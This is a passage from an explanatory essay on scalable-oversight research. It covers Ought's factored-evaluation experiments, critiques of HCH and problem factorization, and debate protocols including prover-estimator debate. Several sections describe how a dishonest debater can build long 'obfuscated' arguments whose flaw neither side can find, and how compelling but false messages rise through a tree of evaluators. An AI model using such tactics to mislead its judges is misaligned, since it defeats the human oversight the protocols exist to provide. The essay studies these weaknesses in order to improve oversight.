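| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees.)

The depth-0 result is no better than chance, as it should be. The median judge assigned a 50% probability to both true and false claims, so people couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge about films. The precision is perfect, but it is based on only two accepted claims. A method that rejected every claim would have had an accuracy of 0.51.

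Going from depth 0 to depth 1 seems to have helped, but going on to depth 2 may have made no difference, since the number of correct verdicts rose only from 33 out of 51 to 34 out of 49. Ought said its results did not show whether accuracy at these two depths differed significantly. Even if Ought had fixed the parameters in advance, 34 correct verdicts out of 49 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 55% and 80%.

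At depth 2, the results differ greatly across three settings for the fitting, even though the judgments are the same in every row.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last two settings look reasonable, and someone who had chosen either before collecting data would have reported that factored evaluation barely worked. Ought had chosen a threshold beforehand, based on its earlier work, but found that the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful.

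With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment, so one sceptic could get a claim rejected. Using the 1st percentile probably worked best because judges were too trusting. Their average for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false, so averaging would have hidden the doubts of the few who noticed a problem. But the lowest judgment tends to fall as more people judge a step, and the number of judges varied from step to step, so some verdicts may have depended on how many people saw the argument.

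The weakest steps provide the best evidence that the judges were picking up something real. Using the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. If Ought had picked those cut-offs in advance, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in a hundred. By this measure, factored evaluation caught some bad arguments but missed most of them. Individual judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

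### Evidence that no short quotation contains

To find out why the method failed, Ought went through the errors under the middle setting in the table above. It counted nine false claims that judges had accepted and twelve true ones they had rejected. (The precision in the table implies eight accepted false claims, so one of Ought's figures is slightly off.)

Some of the accepted claims had a quotation in their favour that was convincing only out of context. Ought's example, which it simplified, is the false claim that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from the review:

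- "activists are rich kids angry at their parents"
- "becomes a movie about slumming brats"

The reviewer was calling a group of immature adults "kids" and "brats", but a judge who sees only these lines will naturally picture teenagers. Various remarks in the review make it fairly clear that they are adults, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate. But no single remark establishes the age of the whole group, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000.

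Ought puts this in terms of probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the supporting quotation and *t* the full text of the review. Then:

- P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6
- P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Someone who has seen only the quotation should think the claim is more than 60% likely, while someone who has read the whole review should think it is less than 10% likely.

One good rebuttal may not be enough. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and the review contains seven separate remarks that each cut the odds by a third. Someone who reads the whole review will end up at about 8% and confidently reject the claim, but a judge who sees only one of the remarks will end up at 50%. The honest expert knows the answer but can't fit enough of the evidence into the space allowed.

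In some cases, a 300-character quotation would have been enough, and the only problem was a tight limit. But a slightly longer quotation won't help when the evidence is spread across the whole review. Ought suggested letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotations. The honest expert could then assert that the activists are adults, and different judges could check the evidence for that claim. This would probably work here, because the remarks about age are separate facts that someone can combine. But it would also make the tree larger, and Ought had already seen that trees could get large.

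Missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine accepted false claims, and ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three; many trees had more than one problem. In one case, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to imply the main claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement.

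This decomposition was not faithful, since the subclaims could all be correct while the main claim was false. One judge had to check whether the main claim followed from the subclaims, so the procedure could have caught the error, but the judges missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and film reviewers don't write sentences listing what they are not excited about.

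The same loss of context made judges reject true claims. In one review, a long paragraph describes a woman named Ruth putting up with a racist at work, a driver who pours smoke into the traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Anyone who reads the paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, although the reviewer never says so there. Indirect or ambiguous evidence like this contributed to six of the twelve rejections of true claims. It is less clear that a larger tree would help with these, because an impression of tone may depend on reading the sentences together, whereas evidence about age comes in separate facts.

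Some of the errors don't count against factored evaluation. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims, and three of the nine accepted claims that were counted as false were not necessarily false. Better quality control could remove those errors, but it would not fix the loss of context.

### How much a weak result should count

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, commented on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the experiments did "not seem very conclusive". He added that Ought had talked about doing more but did not seem to have published any further updates, and asked what had happened and what it implied for approaches based on factored cognition. LessWrong's *Ought* page lists the Relay write-up from July 2020, but that describes work from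 2018. By the end of 2020, Ought's posts were about automating forecasting and a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3.

Ought's weak results are less surprising given its aims as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, understood them. He thought Ought was looking for experiments whose success would help build an argument that a system is safe, not experiments whose failure would show that factored cognition couldn't work. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook without further tricks, such as automating common decompositions, and he didn't think Ought did either. The hope is that iterated amplification will approximate a massive tree of perhaps 2^100 people, and at that scale he expects the reasoning to look nothing like an individual's.

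If Shah is right, a poor result from a tree with four steps is weak evidence against factored cognition, since we would expect one whether or not the method works at scale. It doesn't establish that hard problems can't be divided, a claim the alignment researcher John Wentworth later defended on broader grounds. But if no experiment that Ought could afford could have counted against factored cognition, a funder had less reason to pay for such experiments. The funder would have to justify them by the chance of success or by what Ought learned about running them.

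Ought mostly described its experiments in that second way. It kept them small and changed them from week to week because it wanted feedback on the set-up, and it thought scaling up too early would be a mistake. This is reasonable for a year or so but harder to accept as a permanent answer. Ought spent about $1.7 million in the two years to February 2020 on these experiments, its software and its other work.

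The judges were inexperienced, and better training and clearer instructions might well have reduced the disagreement between them, as Ought suggested. But Ought employees wrote the false arguments and had only a few hundred characters to work with. A model trained to win over judges would probably write much more convincing ones. The accuracy of 0.69 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well factored evaluation would work with AI systems.

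Other features of the experiment should have helped the deeper trees. The expert who built each tree also chose its claim, and was told to pick claims that suited depth 2. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of quotations, although some of the extra text was standard wording. Even so, depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1. This is the most discouraging result in the study, because the case for factored evaluation depends on larger trees being able to settle harder questions.

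In his newsletter, Shah summarised Ought's experiment and advised against reading too much into the low accuracy, which he thought might well be specific to film reviews. He expected better results in settings with clearer answers. That seems likely, and Ought considered starting again with arguments about arithmetic. But people least need a new method of oversight for questions with clear answers. Ought wanted to help with questions such as which climate policies would work, where the evidence is scattered and its meaning often depends on context, and in that respect film reviews may be a fairer test than arithmetic.

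A more useful experiment would have compared trees of several depths while holding constant how much each judge could read. If accuracy had risen steadily with depth, that would have been good evidence for factored evaluation, even if the best tree was still unreliable. If accuracy had stayed flat from depth 1 to depth 5, it would have been much harder to attribute the failure to small trees. Ought said it wanted to show that accuracy improves with depth, and called the comparison between depth 1 and greater depths one of the most interesting follow-ups.

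Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Ought in the month these results appeared. The results were weak evidence that factored evaluation would work, but Ought reported them openly. It released its full dataset, showed how easily different settings could change its headline figure, and listed the flaws in its own experiment. A funder could reasonably have continued to support a team this open about its work, preferably on the understanding that it would compare depths next.

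## John Wentworth's objection that hard problems do not divide well

Ought's participants may have struggled because their trees were small, or because hard questions don't divide into small pieces. John Wentworth favors the second explanation and thinks no experiment was needed to show it. In 2022 he published a self-described rant about "problem factorization", his name for the family of ideas that includes HCH and debate. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and debate an extremely long jury trial, and asks why anyone would trust either when real bureaucracies and jury trials work so badly. He warned that the rant set out his raw intuitions and was harsher than his considered view. Much of his detailed argument is in his replies to critics.

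### The argument

Assembled from the rant and those replies, it goes roughly like this:

1. If factored cognition is to be the main way of making advanced AI safe, people have to divide almost every part of that problem into small pieces, then divide the pieces, and so on down.
2. Finding a good division is itself the hard part of a new problem, because it takes an understanding of how the pieces affect each other.
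3. When the division is poor, the pieces fail where they meet. The people working on the pieces can't see this, and the person above them often knows too little to notice.
4. Large organisations have this same difficulty. Most of their staff mean well, and they would profit enormously from solving it, but they haven't.
5. The workers in HCH are people, or models trained to imitate people, so they will divide problems about as badly.

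Wentworth concludes that HCH and its relatives will miss something essential, and that more layers won't help.

Wentworth doubts that people can divide *every* subproblem of alignment, and he thinks a single failure could spoil the result. He agrees that production lines and competitive markets divide work very well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. He also agrees that 100 people get more done in a month than one person does, but those people can each take on a large chunk of the work, whereas HCH allows each person only a small one.

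That standard may be too demanding. There is usually more than one way to solve a research problem, and a group that can't divide a subproblem might find an approach that avoids it or give it to one expert for a month. Failing to divide a subproblem spoils the result only when no such alternative exists.

Wentworth argues that hard problems are difficult to divide because good interfaces are scarce. An interface is whatever someone working on one piece needs to know about another, including the question, the form of the answer and the shared assumptions. Someone worked out the interfaces on a production line long ago, but when a problem is new, nobody knows yet which details of one piece will matter to the next.

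Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but he expects an owner who is also a lawyer to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He has seen the same thing with product designers and engineers. The owner also can't easily tell whether a lawyer is good or only seems impressive. Hiring an adviser to choose the lawyer doesn't solve this, because the owner then has to judge the adviser.

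Wentworth also cites Ought's Relay games. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the problem alone. The published results were more mixed, and the chains were so short that the games add little to his case.

### Two correct modules that fail together

Suppose a team is building a probe that lands by parachute. One programmer writes a module that measures the probe's height in feet, as its specification requires. Another writes a module that opens the parachute when the height falls below 300, and its specification assumes metres.

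Testers hold the first module at known heights, and it always gives the correct height in feet. When they feed the second module 301, it waits, and when they feed it 299, it opens the parachute. Both modules pass their separate tests, but in flight the parachute opens just below 300 feet (about 91 metres), and the probe hits the ground too fast.

Both programmers followed their specifications. The mistake was in the division, because whoever split the task didn't settle which units one module would pass to the other. Similarly, in the transit example, the people estimating ridership and cost assumed different timetables because whoever split the task hadn't settled on one.

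A third worker could fix this by reading both specifications, comparing the units, and adding a conversion if they differ. This small task takes almost no context, so it suits factored cognition well. But someone already had to know that the first module feeds the second, that units can differ, and that both specifications ought to state them. The new check won't reveal that the first module measures height above sea level while the second needs height above the ground, or that the first module averages its last ten readings, so its output lags as the probe falls. Each of these problems needs its own check, and someone has to think of it. There are also many places to look, since even the small tree of 40 nodes contains 780 pairs of nodes, any of which might depend on the same assumption.

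Engineers would probably catch the mistake by dropping a prototype and watching when the parachute opened. Testing the whole system can expose mismatches that nobody thought of. However, such a test requires someone who can tell whether the system worked, and scalable oversight is for tasks where people can't. Wentworth similarly says that watching HCH run won't show you that it has missed an important question unless you already know the question.

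One reply is that people routinely build enormous systems out of parts they understand. Wentworth answers that he understands transistors, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to train a neural network on it, yet he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. So a person can understand every part, and how the parts connect, without understanding the whole. A commenter responded that people can still choose to combine understandable parts into an understandable whole, but was mainly worried that equally powerful systems nobody understands might be much easier to build.

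Wentworth's example partly supports the commenter. He can follow the machine from transistor to program because engineers designed each layer so that people could use it without thinking about the one below. He loses track only at the neural network, whose inner structure comes from training. So interfaces can be extremely good once someone has found them. But the engineers who found these had years to work, prototypes to test and colleagues to ask, rather than 15 minutes alone with a question.

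### Whether copies would coordinate better than colleagues

Several people objected to the comparison with large organisations. One commenter pointed out that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value at sale or public listing rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth thinks success leads to hiring more than the other way round, and gives the example of Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Someone else guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that output grows with the square root of team size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. Even this would be enough for HCH, which only needs extra workers to add something. But employees spend months on a project and talk to each other constantly, so the figures are weak evidence about work done in tiny isolated steps.

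Wei Dai's objection was more theoretical. Economists mostly explain the inefficiencies of firms and markets by people's conflicting interests. Copies of one well-meaning person have no such conflicts, and in theory HCH has unlimited free labour. Dai is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he asked why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth answers that the shortage is of information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was trying to grab credit, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house that spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what its members could do. The house then began charging members a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance they took of catching Covid, and most of the negotiating stopped. The members already trusted each other to report honestly, but they had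 lacked a quick way to know how bad a given risk would be for everyone else. This supports Wentworth's diagnosis, but it also shows that people with shared goals can sometimes fix the problem with one good rule.

Rohin Shah thinks AI systems could take this much further. A company has to teach a new way of working to every employee, so the work grows with the number of staff. Developers who use many copies of one model only have to work out the procedure once, so they can use a far more elaborate one. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH depends on such procedures, proposals for HCH should make them much more central, and testing them on humans now should be a high priority. He was less impressed by Shah's point that amplification could approximate a tree far larger than any human organisation. He said that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend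 an idea by supposing that things work differently at an enormous scale.

Shah's point about procedures is the best of these replies because no company can do what he describes. But copies share blind spots. If one copy wouldn't think to compare the units, the other thousand probably won't either, whereas a mixed team may include someone who would because they have crashed a probe before.

### Answers that spread because they persuade

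Wentworth also thinks a tree of well-meaning people could produce harmful answers. For example, someone far down the tree might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, each person above passes the message on because it seems important. Whether X is true matters only if it affects how persuasive the message is.

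A tree with ten levels and three subquestions per node has 59,049 people on its bottom level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they produce two kinds of off-topic message:

- One person in 100 writes an ordinary digression, which each reader passes on 20% of the time. That makes about 590 digressions, each with a chance of roughly one in ten million of getting past all ten readers.
- One person in 10,000 writes something so compelling that each reader passes it on 90% of the time. There are only about six of these, but each has a 35% chance of reaching the top, so on average two do.

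The compelling messages are a hundred times rarer at the bottom, yet they are almost the only ones to arrive.

Wentworth thought copies of himself would watch for this and might cope. He added that most people probably believe the same about copies of themselves, and that most of them are probably wrong. He would be much more optimistic if the workers could run experiments, because experiments could expose persuasive falsehoods.

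Designers could also restrict what people are able to send. Someone who compares the waiting times for two transit systems might be allowed to return only two numbers. That would stop most runaway messages, but it would also stop the worker from reporting that both timetables are out of date. Any channel wide enough for an important surprise is wide enough for a persuasive mistake. (Deliberate deception is a harder problem still, and one that debate is meant to handle.)

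### Knowledge that has to stay in the room

The objection from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is about those surprises. In a comment on an essay about factored cognition, he compares a person's understanding to a team meeting. Most people sit quietly until someone suggests an idea that one of them tried last week, and then that person speaks up. He thinks a mind similarly holds many small pieces of knowledge that come up only when they are relevant. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge comes to mind when the code involves a file path. In factored cognition, each person delivers a report and leaves the meeting, so they can't add something important that would have occurred to them an hour later.

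Byrnes gave a more concrete version from his own work. He had been on many teams of ten that designed something better than any member could have alone, but only because they constantly explained things to each other. He often worked on the algorithms, the lasers and the customer's requirements himself, because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. He thinks such a project would have collapsed if the ten people had been replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

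A stronger version of HCH partly addresses this by letting a worker go back to the same assistants repeatedly and give others references to them, so people can call the expert back into the meeting. But someone else has to realise they need the expert, whereas in a real meeting the expert would hear the bad idea and object.

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, argues that people imagine too weak a version of HCH, in which a crowd worker takes a question, thinks briefly and passes parts of it on. He offers two alternatives. In one, an AI safety team writes out 100 million possible questions in advance, with the right subquestions for each, and the "human" is just a lookup in that table. In the other, the team writes a manual on how to divide questions, and trains and monitors the people who apply it. Saunders was mainly concerned with whether HCH would be safe, but a manual would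 also help with Byrnes's problem, because it could include a rule to ask about file paths whenever code has to run on two systems.

A commenter pointed out that using a manual gives up much of what some people liked about amplification, which was that researchers wouldn't have to foresee every important problem in reasoning before building the system. Saunders partly agreed, though he thought people following a manual could still correct some mistakes, such as a typo in a question, and that the team could add many routine checks. The manual also makes Wentworth's difficulty easier to handle without removing it. The people writing it still have to discover good ways to divide problems, but they can take years to do so and talk to each other.

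### Intuition and the case of Ramanujan

Mathematical intuition seems especially hard to divide. In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, quotes Shah on the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who would answer very hard problems immediately and could hardly explain how. Shah said this didn't sound very decomposable.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* recounts one of the puzzles. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and that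 when he asked himself which one, it came to mind.

The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and workers doing small tasks in isolation can easily check it. One adds up the numbers from 1 to 203, another adds up those from 205 to 288, and both get 20,706. They could also find the answer. For house *x* on a street of *n* houses, the two sides balance when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so 451 people could each take one possible value of *n* and test whether the right-hand side is a square number. But dividing the puzzle this way gives only one pair of numbers and doesn't reveal the continued fraction, which was the remarkable part.

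The essay takes the same view of Ramanujan's work in general. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims, so explicit reasoning can verify them, but this doesn't suggest that it could have come up with them. A commenter replied that Ramanujan didn't think in a wholly different way from other brilliant mathematicians, and that a system able to imitate today's best could imitate him too. If so, HCH could have intuitions like his, but only by using workers who already have them.

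Harth thinks the objection misunderstands intuition. People catch a ball without knowing how they predicted its path, and nobody considers this mysterious. In his view, people attribute a result to intuition when they can't explain how they reached it, but the thinking involved is no different in kind from any other. He holds that all thinking consists of steps whose workings are hidden, which he calls primitives. When no single primitive solves a problem, the mind finds a subproblem. To multiply 12 by 17, for example, he works out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and adds the results. He therefore believes ordinary thought already uses factored cognition.

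This is a good answer to anyone who thinks real thinking doesn't involve dividing problems. But Harth is pessimistic about HCH, because people build up primitives through long experience, sometimes over thousands of hours, and a worker with a short time limit can't acquire the ones that take long to learn. He also thinks a person working alone has an advantage because they can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer suggests a better question.

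He models this by supposing that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction *c*, so that after *t* questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. If an HCH worker has time for 20 subquestions and each answer increases their understanding by half, it grows about 3,300-fold. Someone thinking alone has to find their own answers, and might gain only a thousandth as much from each question. They would still catch up after about 16,200 questions, or 45 hours at ten seconds each, and could keep going after the HCH worker had run out of time. The worker could ask assistants which questions to ask, but Harth thinks finding the best questions is about as hard as solving the problem.

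Real progress is much less regular than this, as Harth acknowledges, and the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Still, the model shows why a billion short thoughts might not accomplish what one long one could.

### Whether ordinary reasoning adds up to enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had put a similar challenge to Christiano in an exchange that MIRI published in 2018. He asked how any number of copies of a smart person who knows only arithmetic, and who can learn algebra in a day but exists only for that day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. Yudkowsky chose this technique because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use it. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would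 be very unlikely to think of it.

The copies could solve hard problems by acting as the parts of a computer, each following simple rules while the whole ran a program more capable than any of them. But then their good intentions would give no protection, because none of them would know what the program was doing. Wentworth makes the same point about people who play the part of transistors. HCH therefore has to become highly capable through steps that its workers understand well enough to object to, and being able to run any program in principle doesn't help with that.

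Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thinks people will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each has only a short time. He also said that his argument for safety never assumed that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He hopes to make weak systems that don't optimise for anything harmful, then combine them in a way that adds ability but not harmful optimisation. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and he hoped they could find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiments.

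The textbook exercises that Shah didn't expect small groups to solve would be one demanding test of this kind. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he imagined people who don't know differential geometry attempting the last problem in a textbook on it, with ten minutes each. Harth later gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail at roughly this task, even with 30 minutes per person and the stronger version of HCH.

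### Why judging may divide when inventing does not

Most of these objections are about producing answers, and Harth thinks they largely don't apply to debate, because the judge doesn't have to work out how to divide the problem. He illustrates this by breaking the proof for a university linear algebra exercise into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what λ stands for or what the proof is about. Only two of the seven claims require an explanation of concepts from linear algebra. Yet a person who knew only school algebra would have almost no chance of finding the proof.

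Harth put the chance that debate won't fail for fundamental reasons at about 80%, while expecting serious practical problems. (He noted that the figure is inflated, because it includes cases where a practical problem would stop debate first.)

Wentworth's claim that finding the division is the hard part is much weaker here, but his worry about interfaces still applies. The last of the seven claims is that the other six together prove the result, and it is one of the two that need specialist knowledge. A judge who can check only the algebra has to trust someone else on that last claim. Ought's film-review judges had similar trouble when they accepted subclaims that didn't establish the main claim. Mathematics has strict rules for combining claims, but there are none nearly as reliable for judging a contract or a climate policy, so the judge may need much of the knowledge that dividing the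 work was supposed to make unnecessary.

Neither of the two best-known critics thought funders should have refused to pay for this research. Yudkowsky ended his critique by recommending that people give Christiano as much money as he said he could use. Wentworth called it a great thing that Ought had tested the idea and said a success would be enormously valuable. He complained in 2022 that new researchers were taking up factored cognition faster than experiments could discourage them. A funder convinced by Wentworth's argument would have little reason to pay for more small trees of untrained people, since Wentworth expects those to fail and Shah wouldn't give the failure much weight. The procedures Shah has in mind are a better use of money, because both Shah and Wentworth think they could make a difference.

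## Long arguments whose error no one can locate

Debate avoids many of Wentworth's objections, but it relies on the honest debater to find the flaw in a false argument and point the judge to it. Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, tested this in debates between people. In 2020 they reported that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and much of the later theory of debate is an attempt to deal with it.

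### Debates about icebergs and trains

The debates that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe were about physics problems, involving for example an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters had several ways to mislead a judge, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one:

- A debater could avoid giving precise answers. Under the new rules, both sides had to state explicit claims, and the next round was about one of them.
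- A debater could make true claims that were misleading when taken together. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.
- A debater could use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it had meant. When the debaters are AI systems, the opponent can question a saved copy of the speaker that doesn't know how the debate went on.

Barnes and Christiano found no debate rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has a few wrong steps among so many that a random search is unlikely to find them. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

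Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which every step has to be right, but one is wrong. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong. If they challenge a step at random, they have a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater.

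The judge also learns almost nothing from the challenge. If the judge initially thought the 100-step argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, seeing one correct step lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.7%. The honest debater would have to challenge 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, which is almost as much work for the judge as checking all 100.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those arguments in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Because the debater never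 needs to know which claims are false, questioning the debater doesn't reveal which ones are.

RSA-2048 is a cleaner example. It is a published 617-digit number, and a quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself without finding them. A liar denying this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but a reliable way to identify a false claim would let an honest debater factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

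Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. The honest debater had no similarly simple reply to the physics arguments. Honest arguments about the same physics problems were also long and fragile. In one case, Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of each argument tree, and each already had around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

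Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, but the team then found that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language for every physics question it had been studying. This evidence consists of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often a model would learn to argue this way in training. But training a model to win debates rewards any tactic that wins, and this one worked for people who had far less practice than a model would get.

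### Why factored evaluation has the same problem

Factored evaluation could avoid the search for the flawed step by having a different judge examine each step, so that someone sees the flawed one. But this requires judging the whole tree, which quickly becomes too large. Judges also make mistakes. If each judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and a single rejection is enough to reject the argument (as in Ought's weakest-link rule), then a sound argument with 100 steps would be accepted only 37% of the time. Ought's trees had about four steps each, so its experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem.

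Barnes and Christiano think the problem affects iterated amplification too, even though nobody in it is trying to deceive. Someone could split the question of whether RSA-2048 is prime into a thousand subquestions, each about whether the number has a factor in a certain range. A copy of the model that doesn't know the answer to its subquestion can reasonably say "probably not". Nearly all of these answers will be right, but the person who combines them will wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

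They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would reveal an error whenever the argument was wrong. The argument must therefore be either small or robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many of its steps fail. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

Part of their reason is that people can know things by reasoning step by step or by learning patterns from experience. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be justified in being 90% confident in a diagnosis, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning, but much of what a model learns from data may be more like the doctor's knowledge.

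### What the original theorem assumed

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that perfectly played debates can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, an answer *y* to a question *x* is correct exactly when

∃*c*₁ ∀*c*₂ ∃*c*₃ ∀*c*₄ … *v*(*x*, *y*, *c*₁, *c*₂, …) = true.

Here *c*₁ is the first debater's opening statement, *c*₂ is the reply, and *v* is the judge's verdict on the finished debate. The formula means that the first debater can open with a statement that leaves them a good next statement whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the judge can see who is right.

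This requires very little work from the judge, but the theorem puts no limit on how much the debaters compute. An honest debater with unlimited computation would factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim. The researchers never expected to have such debaters, but they hoped that models would know enough shortcuts to play well anyway. Barnes and Christiano had extended the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

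After the human debates, they called that hope overly optimistic. If the debaters have limited computation, they wrote, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that computation. These conclusions correspond to the complexity class MA, which is roughly the set of problems with a short proof that a judge can check using some random choices. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE, and limiting debate to it gives up the main attraction, which was being able to judge an enormous tree of arguments by following one path through it.

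### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater need only a manageable amount of computation. The honest debater wins even against a much more powerful opponent.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a version in which Alice claims that a computation answers "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds. The computation uses human judgments along the way. Alice goes through it step by step, giving the probability of each possible outcome. Bob can stop her at any step he thinks she got wrong. The judge then tests only that step, by collecting human judgments on it and comparing them with Alice's probabilities. If Bob never stops her, the judge accepts the result.

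This deals with the 100-step argument because Bob checks every step himself. It also stops the liar in the RSA-2048 example. To write out a full argument that the number has no factors, the liar would have to rule out every candidate up to its square root, around 10^308 of them.

The main burden falls on the debaters, who have to write and read the entire argument in a form that people could check. This hinders liars, but it may also hinder honest debaters. A model might determine through a short calculation in its own terms that a bridge design is safe, while the version that a layperson could check runs to millions of steps.

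The theorem also requires that small errors in individual steps can't change the final answer much. Even under the mildest version of this requirement, the judge would need to collect about 20 million human judgments on the disputed step, given the protocol's constants. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is what matters in theory, and a more careful proof could surely reduce it. But nobody could use the protocol in its current form to train a model with real people as judges.

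### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the efficiency of following a single path. They compare their method with doubly-efficient debate using the example of a large software change. Doubly-efficient debate would require the programmer to document how and why every part of the code works. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer only has to say how likely each part is to work, and the programmer has to show where the reviewer is wrong.

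Alice, the prover, gives an answer to the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely "yes" is to be the correct answer. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each one is true, and says how they depend on one another.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

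Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong. At each level, Bob's new estimates are also compared with his earlier one, so he can't change his mind unnoticed. Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's.

In the example with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is 99% likely to be right. This fits his view that the conclusion is false, and he doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Alice now has to pick a step. If she says that step 40 is more likely to be right than Bob thinks, she gains 0.01 points when it is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. Her average gain is

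0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't do better with any other step. In the older form of debate, the honest side lost when nobody could find the flaw, but in this form the liar gains nothing from a flaw that nobody can find.

### Stable and unstable arguments

This is not a complete solution, because honest arguments win only if they are stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho), which is low for stable arguments. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance.

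Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, citing 60 out of 90 that did. Her claim would be false only if at least 15 of those 60 were wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

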